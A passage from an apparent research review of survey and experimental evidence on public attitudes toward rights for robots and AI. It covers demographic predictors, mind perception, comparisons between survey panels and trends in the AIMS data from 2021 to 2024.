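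Some indirect evidence suggests that men and women in the sample differed in this direction. Spencer and Waite found that 60 percent of men and 49 percent of women agreed that science is the only way to get reliable knowledge about the world. Church Times describes a "Campaigning" type of non-religious Briton. Most people in this group have a high level of science knowledge, and 68 percent are men. But neither result is about confidence, and a group with strong views on religion may be unusual in other ways.

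Age could add to the gap or hide part of it. About 27 percent of people under 30 agreed with the human rights item, compared with about 14 percent of older people. If under-30s made up 30 percent of the high-confidence group and 15 percent of the low-confidence group, perhaps because they remember more from school, age would account for about 2 points of the gap. Age and the hypothetical gender split together would then account for 4 to 5 of the 15 points. If older people were more confident instead, adjusting for age would widen the gap.

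The effect of age is easier to predict for qualifications. Pupils first sat GCSEs in 1988, so the 45 percent of respondents who were 50 or older in 2021 had taken earlier exams, such as O levels, or none at all. The questionnaire did not list O levels, so a 60-year-old with one in chemistry might have chosen "GCSE" as the nearest option or taken the question literally and chosen "no qualification". People without a science qualification were probably older than the rest, both for this reason and because more pupils used to leave school without exams. If under-30s were 5 percent of the unqualified group and 25 percent of the GCSE group, age alone would account for 2.6 of the 6 points between the groups.

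Qualifications can't fully explain the gap in agreement between the high- and low-confidence groups either. The high-confidence group is much larger than the number of people with advanced qualifications, so at least four in ten of its members did not report a science qualification above A level. Even if confidence followed qualifications as closely as possible, with the best-qualified people in the high group and the least-qualified in the low one, the agreement rates by qualification would produce 21 percent agreement in the high group and 13 percent in the low one. That gap of about 8 points is roughly half of the real one.

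People with no science qualification agreed about as often as people with low confidence (11 and 10 percent), and people with postgraduate qualifications about as often as people with high confidence (26 and 25 percent). If nearly all of the unqualified had low confidence and nearly all of the postgraduates had high confidence, confidence could account for the whole difference between the two education groups. The actual overlap must be smaller, since some people who left school at 15 read a great deal about science and feel sure of what they know. Still, confidence is the more likely of the two predictors to matter independently of the other.

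A proper test would put gender, age, general education, science qualification, science confidence and quiz results, all of which the survey collected, into one regression. It would use two quiz scores, one counting right answers, whether "definitely" or "probably", and the other counting "definitely" answers, whether right or wrong. Comparing people with the same number of right answers would then show whether those who answered "definitely" more often were also more likely to agree.

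Even this would not show that learning science changes people's minds about robots, because a teenager's love of science fiction may lead them to choose science subjects, grow up confident about science and expect robots to have rights.

### Science education or education in general

The survey's question about qualifications covers only science and religion, so someone with a PhD in history and a GCSE in biology falls into the same science category as someone who left school at 16 with the same GCSE. People with a PhD in science have also spent many years in education, which may matter more than the subject they studied.

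A university education might make people more open to robot rights for reasons that have little to do with science. Students get used to discussing hypothetical cases, and many come across arguments about why humans have rights and whether animals should. Graduates also tend to have higher incomes and may worry less about how robots will affect their jobs.

Waite and Spencer do not report the human rights item by general education, but they do report attitudes to self-driving cars that way. The share who disagreed that they would be reluctant to get in one was 15 percent among people who finished full-time education by 15, 28 percent among those who finished after 19, and 39 percent among those still in full-time education. General schooling therefore predicted openness to self-driving cars, as science qualifications did, though the figure for current students probably reflects their youth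 more than their schooling.

Waite and Spencer found no association between advanced qualifications in religion and lower reluctance about self-driving cars. If studying any subject made people more open to new machines, this association should appear, so its absence suggests that the subject matters. The evidence is weak, though, because very few people study religion at a high level, and only 38 respondents had a master's degree in it.

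Science education also predicts openness to an AI companion. Twelve percent of people with no science qualification would consider getting one, compared with 31 percent of those with a science PhD. The odds ratio is 3.3, slightly larger than the 2.7 for the human rights item. As with gender, the pattern extends beyond rights. People with science degrees may be more comfortable with new machines because they work with them, or people who already like machines may be more likely to study science.

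A better test would compare people with the same level of education in different subjects. If physics graduates agreed with the human rights item more often than history graduates of the same age and gender, level of education could not explain the difference. Researchers could run a version of this test on the British data by taking people who finished education after age 19 and comparing those who have a science qualification above A level with those who don't.

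### Confidence is different from trust

Science confidence is confidence in one's own scientific knowledge, while trust in science is trust in other people and institutions. A retired chemist may have high science confidence but low trust because she thinks companies corrupt most published research. Someone who failed every science exam may have little science confidence but trust his doctor completely.

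The questionnaire included a few statements about trust, such as "Science changes too much to be completely trustworthy", and asked whether the dangers of science outweigh its benefits. Spencer and Waite found that 9 percent of respondents agreed that they do and 65 percent disagreed. Only 17 percent agreed with the human rights item, so at least 48 percent viewed science favorably on this question but didn't agree that robots will have human rights.

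No published study seems to test whether people who trust scientists are more likely to support rights for AI. The direction of any effect isn't obvious. Experts disagree about whether a machine could have a mind, so if trust makes people adopt scientists' views, the result will depend on which scientists they listen to.

Belief in what science can achieve may be more directly connected to the human rights item. In the British survey, 32 percent of men and 27 percent of women agreed that science will be able to explain everything one day. Someone who thinks this probably expects science to explain the mind too, and people may eventually be able to build what they can explain. People could hold that belief without trusting today's scientists or knowing much science. Comparing answers to the two statements would show whether they are related.

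### What AI researchers think

If knowing more science made people more supportive of rights for machines, AI researchers might be more supportive than the public. The best evidence comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. Both groups answered the same questions about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that perceives and feels things from its own point of view.

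The researchers had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2022. Only 6.2 percent of those who received the invitation took part, but the email mentioned no topic beyond AI, so a special interest in machine minds is unlikely to explain who answered. The researchers who took part received the equivalent of $50. The public sample came from Prolific and matched the US population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, although Prolific's participants tend to be better educated than other Americans.

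| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that some AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median chance that no AI ever will | 10% | 25% |
| Agree that AI with subjective experience should have computing rights | 35% | 49% |
| Agree that developers should never choose to build such AI | 17% | 41% |
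| Agree that developers should start using safeguards now | 68% | 85% |

The public and the researchers did not differ significantly on when they expected AI to have subjective experience. In both groups, the median estimate of the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent was 2050. Their forecasts differed most clearly on the chance that no AI would ever have subjective experience, which the public put at 37 percent on average and the researchers at 29 percent.

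The researchers and the public were both divided on whether to protect the welfare of such AI for its own sake, with no significant difference between them. Both groups also needed about the same confidence that an AI had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration (a median of 65 percent for researchers and 67 percent for the public).

The AI researchers were less supportive than the public of computing rights, which here included "self-development". The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.048) after Dreksler and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, so it needs to be replicated. If it is real, one possible reason is that self-development sounds harmless to most people but makes AI researchers think of a system that improves itself without supervision.

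The researchers also opposed restrictions more often, perhaps because these could affect their work. Two-thirds disagreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, compared with 41 percent of the public.

These results fit the British ones better than they first appear to. The human rights item is about what people expect to happen, and AI researchers were more likely than the public to think that machines will one day have experiences, which is a reason to expect that rights will follow. But the researchers were no more generous than the public about how people should treat such a machine. Knowing more science may change what people think machines could become without changing how they think machines should be treated.

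Knowing more about AI in particular may even reduce support for rights for existing systems. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but there was no task for which most AI researchers thought so. An ordinary user who sees a chatbot write a convincing novel might therefore conclude that it has feelings, while an AI researcher would think it was only a capable program.

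The comparison is a limited test of scientific expertise because AI researchers are experts in building AI, and most have no special training in ethics or the science of consciousness. They also come from many countries, including China and Israel, and probably include a higher share of men than the public sample. Dreksler and colleagues did not adjust the comparison for these differences. For their exploratory regressions, they list age, gender, AI use, political views and religiosity, but not education.

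A survey could put the British human rights item to physicists, AI researchers and historians with similar levels of education. If the physicists and AI researchers both agreed more often than the historians, scientific training in general would more likely explain the difference, whereas knowledge of AI would be the more likely explanation if only the AI researchers agreed more often.

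## Beliefs about machine minds, contact with AI, politics and religion

Mind perception, or how far a person credits something with thoughts, feelings or intentions, seems to predict attitudes to rights for robots and AI better than age or gender, although few studies measure both. But experiments that give people reason to think an AI has feelings change their moral views only slightly.

### Expected capacities and the rights people would grant

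De Graaf and colleagues asked 439 people which rights robots should have and what future robots would be like. The questions about future robots covered feelings, thinking and interaction (the ability to learn, talk, move around and perceive the world). All three groups in the study expected robots to be good at interaction. The most favorable group also expected them to think and feel, the middle group expected them to think but was more doubtful about feelings, and the least favorable group doubted both.

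The groups differed much less in their demographics. Cramér's V measures how strongly two characteristics are related, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The published test results imply values of 0.02 for gender, 0.09 for education, 0.11 for age and 0.17 for continent. Within the middle group, by contrast, the correlation between expecting robots to have feelings and supporting sociopolitical rights, such as voting and owning property, was 0.44.

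The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. It may understate the importance of beliefs, because people in the same group already had similar views, which left less variation to predict. But participants gave both sets of answers on rating scales in one sitting, so people who tend to choose high numbers would create some correlation whatever they believed.

The table shows which expected capacity best predicted support for rights within each group and how much of the variation in support the full statistical model explained.

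| Group | Best predictor, sociopolitical rights | Variation explained | Best predictor, computing rights | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favorable | Thinking | 23% | Interaction | 14% |
| Middle | Feelings | 19% | Interaction | 17% |
| Least favorable | Thinking | 41% | Thinking | 25% |

Expected feelings were the best predictor only in the middle group. The other two groups may have agreed too much about feelings for small differences to matter.

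The 41 percent is less impressive than it looks, because that model also included how convincing people found arguments for robot rights based on thinking. People who find those arguments convincing are already close to supporting the rights.

### Feelings matter more than planning

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 US adults rated real AI systems, including ChatGPT, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Jennie, a companion robot puppy, along with other things ranging from a rock to an adult human. They judged each one's agency (how well it can plan and control itself), experience (how much it can feel pain and pleasure) and moral patiency (here, how wrong it would be to harm it and how much moral concern it deserves).

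Among the AI systems, perceived experience had more than twice the effect of perceived agency on moral patiency. People therefore seem to care more about whether a machine can feel than about how well it plans. But they rated all the systems low on experience. Jennie had the highest average, at 17 out of 100, far below the ant's. ChatGPT's average was not significantly different from the rock's.

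Moral patiency scores were higher, ranging from 18 for the Roomba to 36 for Jennie, so perceived feelings in machines cannot be the only reason people object to harming them. A self-driving Tesla scored higher on moral patiency than the companion chatbot Replika, although participants thought Replika could feel more. They may have been thinking about the cost of a wrecked car or the danger to its passengers.

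### How a conjoint experiment isolates one feature

Jennie looks like a puppy, responds to touch and provides company, so researchers cannot tell from its high rating which of these features mattered. They can separate the features' effects with a conjoint experiment, in which they invent beings and assign each one's features at random.

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, showed 1,163 US adults 13 pairs of artificial beings and asked which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. In one example, the first being was very cooperative, had a robot-like body and was the subject of scientific experiments. The second was somewhat cooperative, had a human-like body and provided companionship. Each participant saw seven of eleven possible features.

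A single choice is hard to interpret because the two beings differ in several ways. But the features are assigned at random, so the other differences even out over about 30,000 descriptions. Beings that strongly express emotions are no more likely than unemotional ones to have a human-like body or a complex program. If participants choose the emotional beings 22 percentage points more often, the emotions must be the reason, apart from a small margin for chance.

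| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 24 points |
| Expresses emotions | 22 points |
| Recognizes emotions | 18 points |
| Cooperates with humans | 18 points |
| Has a human-like body | 16 points |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12 points |
| Communicates in human language | 11 points |
| Acts without human control | 11 points |
| Has a complex program | 9 points |
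| Is highly intelligent | 8 points |

Most rows compare having the feature "to a great extent" with not having it at all. The row for intelligence instead compares a highly intelligent being with a somewhat intelligent one, which probably makes the effect of intelligence look smaller. For the eleventh feature, the being's purpose, participants chose companions 8 to 12 points more often than beings meant for business, entertainment or experiments.

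Four of the five largest effects came from features that help a machine get along with people. The researchers suggest that people see AI as a threat and give the most moral consideration to machines that seem to have good intentions. This explanation is plausible, but participants may instead have taken a machine's moral judgment as a sign of a richer mind.

The descriptions never said that a being felt anything, because some people think this is impossible for an AI. Participants had to judge from its behavior whether it did. Trying to avoid damage might suggest pain, yet it had only about half the effect of expressing emotions. This may be because even simple machines avoid damage, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that stops at the top of the stairs.

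The experiment ranks features but cannot show how many people think it is wrong to harm an AI, because participants had to choose one being from every pair. Someone sure that no machine will ever feel anything might have chosen whichever seemed more human. The experiment also asked about harm, not legal rights.

### Telling people that an AI can feel

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tested sentience more directly. In four experiments, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came into the room. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when it noticed the breeze, then stopped doing math to read about wind. Other participants read that Corion lacked these capacities.

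Participants then rated Corion's mind and said how people should treat robots and AIs. The table shows the difference each description made, in standard deviations. The figures for experiments 3 and 4 are converted from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Description of Corion | Effect on perceived mind | Effect on moral treatment of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | 1.5 | 0.4 |
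| 2 | Sentient | 2.1 | 0.2 (not significant) |
| 3 | Autonomous | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Sentient | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Autonomous | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Sentient | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Suppose we randomly pick one person from those in experiment 4 who read that Corion was sentient and one from those who read that it was not. The first would attribute more mind to Corion than the second would about 92 percent of the time, but would favor better treatment of AIs than the second would only about 58 percent of the time.

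One likely reason is that participants rated Corion's mind but were asked about the treatment of AIs in general. Someone could accept that Corion enjoys a breeze and still see no reason to treat ChatGPT differently. The experiments may therefore understate how much moral views would change if people came to believe that real AIs had feelings.

Alternatively, surveys may exaggerate the influence of beliefs about minds. People may credit robots with feelings because they already care about them. Both explanations could be partly right. Asking participants in an experiment how people should treat Corion itself would help separate the two.

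Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience raises moral consideration more than autonomy does, but the difference is small. In experiment 4, AI with both capacities did not clearly receive more moral consideration than AI with either one alone. Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested it, while sentience did so in only one of three.

An AI's own claim to be sentient probably persuades people even less than a researcher's description of a sentient AI. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that such claims have a limited effect on people's beliefs, although more immersive or emotional encounters might have a larger effect.

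### People who rule out machine feelings

Little research distinguishes people who are certain that no digital system could ever be sentient from people who merely think it unlikely. Dreksler and colleagues asked US adults how likely it was that no AI would ever have subjective experience, but the average answer doesn't show how many were certain.

Researchers use the term substratism for caring less about machines because of what they are made of. A person with a strong substratist bias would care less about a silicon machine even if it could suffer. Denying that machines can feel is a different position. Margaret, for example, would still want the law to protect a machine that could suffer.

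Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 300 Americans and tested a long list of psychological predictors, including openness to new experiences and feeling threatened by AI. The four strongest were:

- substratism, which predicted less moral consideration
- identifying as a science fiction fan
- positive emotions toward AIs
- techno-animism, the belief that technological objects can have a soul or life force.

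Some of these predictors overlap heavily with what they predict. Prejudice against AIs because they aren't biological is almost the same as thinking they matter less, so the strong association is not surprising. Science fiction is a more informative predictor, because someone can love robot films without thinking that robots have interests. But people who already sympathize with robots may seek out such films.

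Pauketat and Anthis treated mind perception as one part of moral consideration, so their results do not show how well it predicts the other parts. But their factor analysis placed it in a different group from what they call practical consideration, which suggests that attributing minds to AIs and being willing to do something for them are partly separate attitudes.

The preprint *Substratism*, which draws on five studies, reports that people grant AIs little moral concern even when researchers describe them as indistinguishable from humans. This could be prejudice, as the term implies, or people might believe that only living tissue can produce feelings, so a machine could seem exactly like a human and still feel nothing. Researchers could test for prejudice by looking only at people who accept that a particular machine feels as much as a human, and checking whether they still care less about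 the machine.

### Contact with robots and chatbots

Spence and colleagues (2018) had either a human or a robot ask 167 students to sign a petition for robot rights, and 46 percent said they would. That is much higher than the 17 percent who agreed with the British human rights item. But the participants were students, and refusing a request may be harder than disagreeing with a statement in an online survey.

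The margin of error for the 46 percent figure is nearly 8 points. If each petitioner approached about half the students, the margin for the difference between the two groups would be about 15 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of being asked by a robot.

In De Graaf and colleagues' study, the most favorable group seemed to include more people who encountered robots at least occasionally, and the least favorable group seemed to include more people who rarely or never did. The relationship was about as weak as the one with age (a Cramér's V of 0.11) and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.071). Knowing about robots or working in computing made no clear difference. AIMS also found no significant difference between owners of AI devices and other people, so there is little evidence that ordinary contact with machines makes people more favorable to robot rights.

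AI companions may be different because people can form relationships with them. Ladak, Harris and Anthis describe a study in which Replika users felt guilty about causing the chatbot's "death" by deleting the app, or about being unable to give it enough emotional support. Some users do react morally to their companions, though this doesn't necessarily mean they want legal protection for them.

*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes a survey and interviews with people who used ChatGPT or Replika heavily. ChatGPT users and Replika users had different attitudes toward chatbots and AI. The products themselves could have caused this difference, since Replika offers companionship while many people use ChatGPT for practical help. People who already think a chatbot can care about them may also be more likely to choose Replika.

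The same problem affects Verasight's finding of fairly high support for AI rights among people who had used AI for emotional support. These conversations may have made them more sympathetic to AI, or people who were already sympathetic may have been more willing to confide in it. Researchers could learn more by surveying people before they first try an AI companion and again a few months later, and comparing any change with that of similar people who never try one.

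### General attitudes to robots and politics

Lima and colleagues measured general attitudes with part of an established scale of how negatively people feel about interacting with robots. People with more positive attitudes rated robot and AI rights higher (*p* < 0.001). In a sample of 1,270, however, even a correlation of 0.1 would be that significant, so the result does not show that general attitudes strongly predict these ratings. Participants also answered the attitude questions last, after rating the rights twice and reading a text favorable to legal personhood, and both may have affected how they felt about robots.

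Liberals and moderates both rated the eleven rights at least 0.21 points higher than conservatives did on the scale from −2 to +2. This difference is about 0.23 standard deviations, while the difference between participants under 35 and older ones is at least 0.3. By this measure, political views and age predict support about equally well, and neither is a strong predictor.

All three political groups probably opposed the rights on average. If liberals and moderates scored exactly 0.21 points higher than conservatives, their average would be about −0.6 and the conservative average about −0.8. The texts did not bring the groups closer, since the difference afterward was at least 0.26 points.

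Age could account for part of the political difference. It would explain roughly a quarter if 50 percent of liberals and moderates were under 35, compared with 30 percent of conservatives. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* found a similar political difference in views on AI personhood but also did not adjust for age.

Political views may affect what people expect as well as what they want. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025), in *World-making for a future with sentient AI*, found that political orientation, mind perception and the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things each helped predict every forecast about sentient AI that they examined. Liberals and conservatives could therefore differ on a question like the British human rights item even if they were equally willing to grant robots rights.

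No poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to report American views on AI rights by party, so it is unclear whether they now divide along party lines. Votes in state legislatures suggest that politicians do not. For example, Tennessee's House approved its new definition of "person" almost unanimously.

This could change if more people came to think AI was sentient. The essay *AI rights will divide us* predicts a period of confusion and disagreement over AI sentience and its moral and legal implications. But people could disagree without splitting along party lines. A religious conservative might oppose AI rights because they believe humans are special, and a left-wing trade unionist might oppose them because companies could use the AI's legal status to avoid responsibility.

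### Religion

In the British survey, Waite and Spencer found no real difference on the human rights item between non-religious people, Christians and followers of other religions. People more inclined to believe in God were slightly less receptive to robot rights. Religious practice made more difference, though mainly to how many people disagreed.

| Religious practice | Agree | Disagree | Midpoint or don't know |
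|---|---|---|---|
| Never pray | 18% | 54% | 28% |
| Pray occasionally | 14% | 58% | 28% |
| Pray at least weekly | 16% | 63% | 21% |
| Never read holy texts | 17% | 57% | 26% |
| Read holy texts occasionally | 19% | 58% | 23% |
| Read holy texts frequently | 14% | 67% | 19% |

People who prayed at least weekly were 9 percentage points more likely to disagree than people who never prayed, but only 2 points less likely to agree. Most of the difference in disagreement arose because fewer people who prayed at least weekly chose the midpoint or "don't know". Among people who took a side, 20 percent of those who prayed at least weekly agreed, compared with 25 percent of those who never prayed.

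Prayer was a much weaker predictor of agreement than age, gender or science confidence. The odds of agreeing were about 1.15 times as high for people who never prayed as for people who prayed frequently. For the other three predictors, the odds ratios were between 1.8 and 2.2.

Even the small difference in agreement could be due to gender. If women made up 60 percent of people who prayed frequently and 45 percent of people who never prayed, the lower agreement among women would account for more than half of the 2-point difference. Waite and Spencer did not adjust the results for gender or age.

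Religious people might reject robot rights partly because they are more likely to see humans as special, a pattern that Waite and Spencer observed across their survey. People with a more literal view of the Bible were more resistant to robot rights, which fits this explanation. Yet 12 percent of those who took the Bible literally expected robots to have souls one day, compared with 5 percent of all respondents. Waite and Spencer suggest that these respondents may believe God can give a soul to anything. Only 169 people took the Bible literally, so the true share of literalists who expect robots to have souls could be about 7 to 17 percent.

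Different religions may also influence people in opposite directions. Waite and Spencer's British survey combined Jews, Hindus, Muslims, Sikhs and Buddhists into one group of 481 people, which could hide differences among them. In Pauketat and Anthis's American survey, techno-animism was one of the strongest predictors of moral consideration. Scholars have traced this belief partly to Shinto in Japan, so a survey there might find a stronger link between religion and support for robot rights than the British one did.

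## Whether the samples represent the public, and whether opinion is changing

Most surveys on rights for robots and AI recruit people from opt-in panels, whose members may hold unusual views about AI even when their demographics match the census. In 2024, the AIMS researchers tested how much the choice of panel matters by asking two groups of Americans the same questions.

### The same questions on two platforms

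In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 1,099 adults from Ipsos and other large panels and 1,510 from Prolific. They chose Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, race and political affiliation. The two samples' answers still differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions.

That figure is a poor guide to how large the differences were, because with samples this big a gap of about 4 percentage points is statistically significant. Some gaps were much larger. For example, 66 percent of the Ipsos sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57 percent of the Prolific sample.

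The Prolific respondents were more liberal, less religious and better educated than the Ipsos respondents (51 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39 percent). More of them had talked with a robot or AI (64 percent, compared with 29 percent). They showed less moral concern, even though liberals tend to be more favorable to AI rights. They were also less likely to think that sentient AI already exists (11 percent, compared with 17 percent), although more of them thought sentient AI was possible.

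The table gives the average scores. The third column of figures converts the published test statistics into standard deviations.

| Score | Ipsos | Prolific | Gap in standard deviations | Share of gap that demographics explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for various AIs | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.45 | 4% |
| Mind perception (0 to 100) | 45.6 | 40.6 | 0.22 | −44% |
| Caution about developing sentient AI (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.17 | 8% |
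| Perceived threat (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.47 | 0.17 | −40% |
| Support for policies and activism on behalf of AI (1 to 7) | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.16 | −111% |
| Concern about how people treat sentient AI (1 to 7) | 3.98 | 3.79 | 0.14 | −120% |

The gap was by far the largest for moral concern. That score averages answers about eleven kinds of AI, such as companion robots and video game characters, and respondents aren't told that any of them can feel. The statement on legal rights for sentient AI is part of the score for policies and activism, where the gap was about a third as large.

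### How much demographics explain

The last column comes from a method called the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. It divides the gap between two averages into a part that the groups' measured characteristics can account for and a remainder. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. A regression estimates how the score varies with each characteristic among otherwise similar people. Suppose people who have talked with an AI score 0.1 points higher on moral concern.
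2. The researchers multiply that number by the difference between the samples. The share who had talked with an AI was 35 percentage points higher on Prolific, so Prolific's average should be 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035 points higher.
3. They divide the result by the real gap. Prolific's average was actually 0.43 points lower, so talking with an AI would explain −8 percent of the gap. The minus sign means that this characteristic makes the gap harder to explain.
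4. They add up the percentages for all the characteristics. The rest of the gap must come from something the model leaves out.

For moral concern, the total was 4.3 percent, or about 0.02 of the 0.43 points. Demographics can matter more than this total implies, because contributions in opposite directions cancel out. Exposure to AI, for example, contributed −9 percent, because people with more exposure showed more concern and the Prolific sample had more of them.

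Given their characteristics, Prolific respondents would be expected to score about 0.25 points higher than the Ipsos sample on policies and activism, but they scored 0.23 points lower. Weighting the Prolific sample to resemble the Ipsos one would therefore roughly double the gap.

Income accounts for about a third of that −111 percent, and the income figures look odd. Only 6 percent of the Prolific sample reported incomes of at least $100,000, compared with 47 percent of the less educated Ipsos sample. If one group reported personal income and the other household income, the contribution of income means little. Even without income, the demographic differences would probably predict a gap in the opposite direction from the one observed.

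### Which sample is closer to the public?

Pauketat and colleagues treat the Ipsos sample as the benchmark because it matched the census on more characteristics. But both samples were opt-in, so although the comparison shows that at least one misrepresents the public, we can't tell which.

There is some reason to doubt the Ipsos sample too. Its members scored higher than Prolific's on all six measures, including how much they cared about AI, how threatened they felt by it, and how strongly they supported a ban and policies to protect sentient AI. They may have held all these views, or more of them may have tended to agree with whatever they read, which researchers call acquiescence. Random clicking is a less likely explanation, because it would pull averages toward the midpoint of 4, and the Ipsos averages for caution and threat were further above 4 than Prolific's.

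When Pauketat and colleagues considered acquiescence in the 2021 results, they were reassured that respondents had also agreed with less friendly statements, such as that robots and AIs should be subservient to humans. This is good evidence that respondents weren't just trying to seem kind, but it does little to rule out acquiescence, because people who agree with everything would agree with both kinds of statement.

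A better test would show a random half of the sample the opposite statement, "I oppose granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs". Without acquiescence, the shares agreeing with the two statements should add up to about 100 percent, counting only people with an opinion. A total of 110 percent would suggest that about 10 percent of people agree with either version.

### What this means for other studies

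Much of the research on how people see digital minds, including the experiments on the imaginary assistant Corion, recruited participants on Prolific. Researchers often use Prolific because it is cheap and fast. Pauketat and colleagues estimate that Ipsos costs 40 to 50 percent more and takes about twice as long.

Unrepresentative samples affect experiments less than they affect opinion polls. In the Corion studies, the people who read that the AI was sentient came from the same pool as those who read that it was not. If everyone on Prolific shows slightly less concern than the public, the difference between the two groups stays the same. That difference would be misleading only if Prolific users also react to the description differently from the public, for example because they have used chatbots more and find a sentient one harder to believe in.

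Percentages are more sensitive to who is sampled. Dreksler and colleagues found that 49 percent of Prolific users supported computing rights for AI with subjective experience, compared with 35 percent of AI researchers. A gap of 0.16 standard deviations, like the one on policies and activism, would equal about 6 percentage points here. Support among members of the Ipsos panels might then have been about 55 percent, which would widen the difference between the public and the researchers.

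Nobody has run a similar comparison for the British human rights item, which YouGov asked only of its own panel. The item's standard margin of error is only about 1 point, but the 9-point gap on the ban shows that the choice of panel can change a result by far more. If the British result were off by as much as 5 points, between 12 and 22 percent of the public would agree, which is still a minority.

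### Careless answers and the age gap

Some panel members rush through surveys to collect the reward, and others give silly answers for fun. If young people do this more often, they could appear more favorable to robot rights than they are. In the British survey, 27 percent of people under 30 agreed with the human rights item, compared with about 14 percent of everyone else. Whether careless answers could explain the whole gap depends partly on how many young people gave them.

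Whether careless answers could explain the higher agreement among young respondents depends on how careless people answer. Someone who picks at random from the six options will agree a third of the time. Even if all the older respondents were careful, about two-thirds of the young ones would have had to click at random to raise agreement from 14 to 27 percent, which is not believable. But if careless people always agree, 15 percent of the young respondents would be enough.

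Other answers in the same survey make this second possibility unlikely too. In the same grid of statements, only 7 percent of respondents agreed that they would prefer a robot surgeon, and age made no difference. If 15 percent of young people had agreed with everything, at least 15 percent would have agreed with this statement, and young people would have stood out. They were also less likely than others to agree that they would be reluctant to get in a self-driving car. Careless answers may have widened the age gap a little, but they probably didn't create it.

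Chatbots are a newer source of false answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a preprint in which fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written. The figure was about 16 percent among 400 responses from a thirteenth company. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, so an independent check would be useful. A tool that examines text may also miss chatbots that only tick boxes.

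ChatGPT did not exist when YouGov ran the British survey, so it cannot have affected the result. It could affect the result if the question were asked again. If a new survey found a change of a few points, researchers would first need to rule out that chatbots answering as panel members had caused it.

### What changed between 2021 and 2024

In the AIMS survey, 37.2 percent of people with an opinion supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2021, and 38 percent did in 2023. The margin of error for the change is about 4.5 points, so support could have risen by as much as 5 points or fallen by nearly 4. ChatGPT's release between the two waves was therefore followed by at most a modest shift. About 14.5 percent of respondents had no opinion in 2021, so supporters made up 32 percent of the whole sample that year.

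Opinion sounds less stable in a later summary of the project, where Pauketat writes that perceptions of mind and moral concern for AI welfare "significantly increased from 2021 to 2023". Both are combined scores, and neither includes the statement on legal rights. Agreement with single statements about how people should treat sentient AI did not rise. The share agreeing that sentient AIs deserve respect went from 75 to 71 percent, and support for welfare standards also fell slightly, though neither change was significant.

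Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 questions and scores between 2021 and 2023 and found that only nine had changed significantly. About five would normally appear significant by chance alone, so they corrected for this with a stricter test. By 2023, people felt more threatened by AI, thought sentient AI more likely within 100 years and showed more moral concern for animal-like companion robots. They also attributed more mind to existing AIs, particularly the ability to think analytically.

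Support for rights didn't rise along with perceived thinking, perhaps partly because seeing ChatGPT solve a math problem in 2023 gave people no new reason to believe that machines can suffer. Ladak and colleagues found that perceived feelings matter much more than planning and self-control when people judge whether it is wrong to harm an AI.

Pauketat and colleagues suggest another possibility, that growing attention to the dangers of AI may reduce sympathy for it. Their evidence is weak because the falls in support for protecting AI could be due to chance. In the 2021 data, caution about developing sentient AI was unrelated to moral consideration for it.

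Beliefs about sentience barely changed over a longer period, from 2021 to 2024. In both years, 35 percent of respondents thought sentient AI was possible, while the share who thought it already existed went from 18 to 17 percent. Apparently few people came to believe that machines can feel, even though chatbots became household products in those years.

Opinion on banning sentient AI did change, although the published figures are confusing at first sight:

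| Survey | Support for a ban on sentient AI |
|---|---|
| AIMS 2021 | 58% |
| AIMS 2023 | 62% |
| AIMS supplement, 2023 | 69% |
| AIMS 2024, Ipsos and other panels | 66% |
| AIMS 2024, Prolific | 57% |

The two figures for 2023 come from different people and questionnaires. The main survey was largely about moral consideration, while the supplement focused on the risks, safety and regulation of AI. Respondents who have just answered questions about AI disasters may be more willing to support a ban. The 7-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce, so the context or wording probably affected the answers.

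The three main waves are the best guide to a trend because they used the same kind of sample. Support rose from 58 to 62 to 66 percent. Each step could be chance, but the total increase of 8 points is larger than its margin of error of about 5. If the researchers had switched to Prolific in 2024, they would have recorded 57 percent and concluded that support had not changed since 2021.

The text of the 2024 comparison emphasizes the ban rather than legal rights, so the 2021 and 2023 results are still the clearest evidence of attitudes toward rights. Pauketat mentions another wave and a supplement in 2025 but gives no results from them.

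### How fast could generations change the result?

Opinion can also change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger ones reach adulthood. If today's young Britons keep their views, agreement with the human rights item should rise over time. A simple calculation shows how slowly this would happen. It assumes that:

- everyone keeps the view they held in 2021
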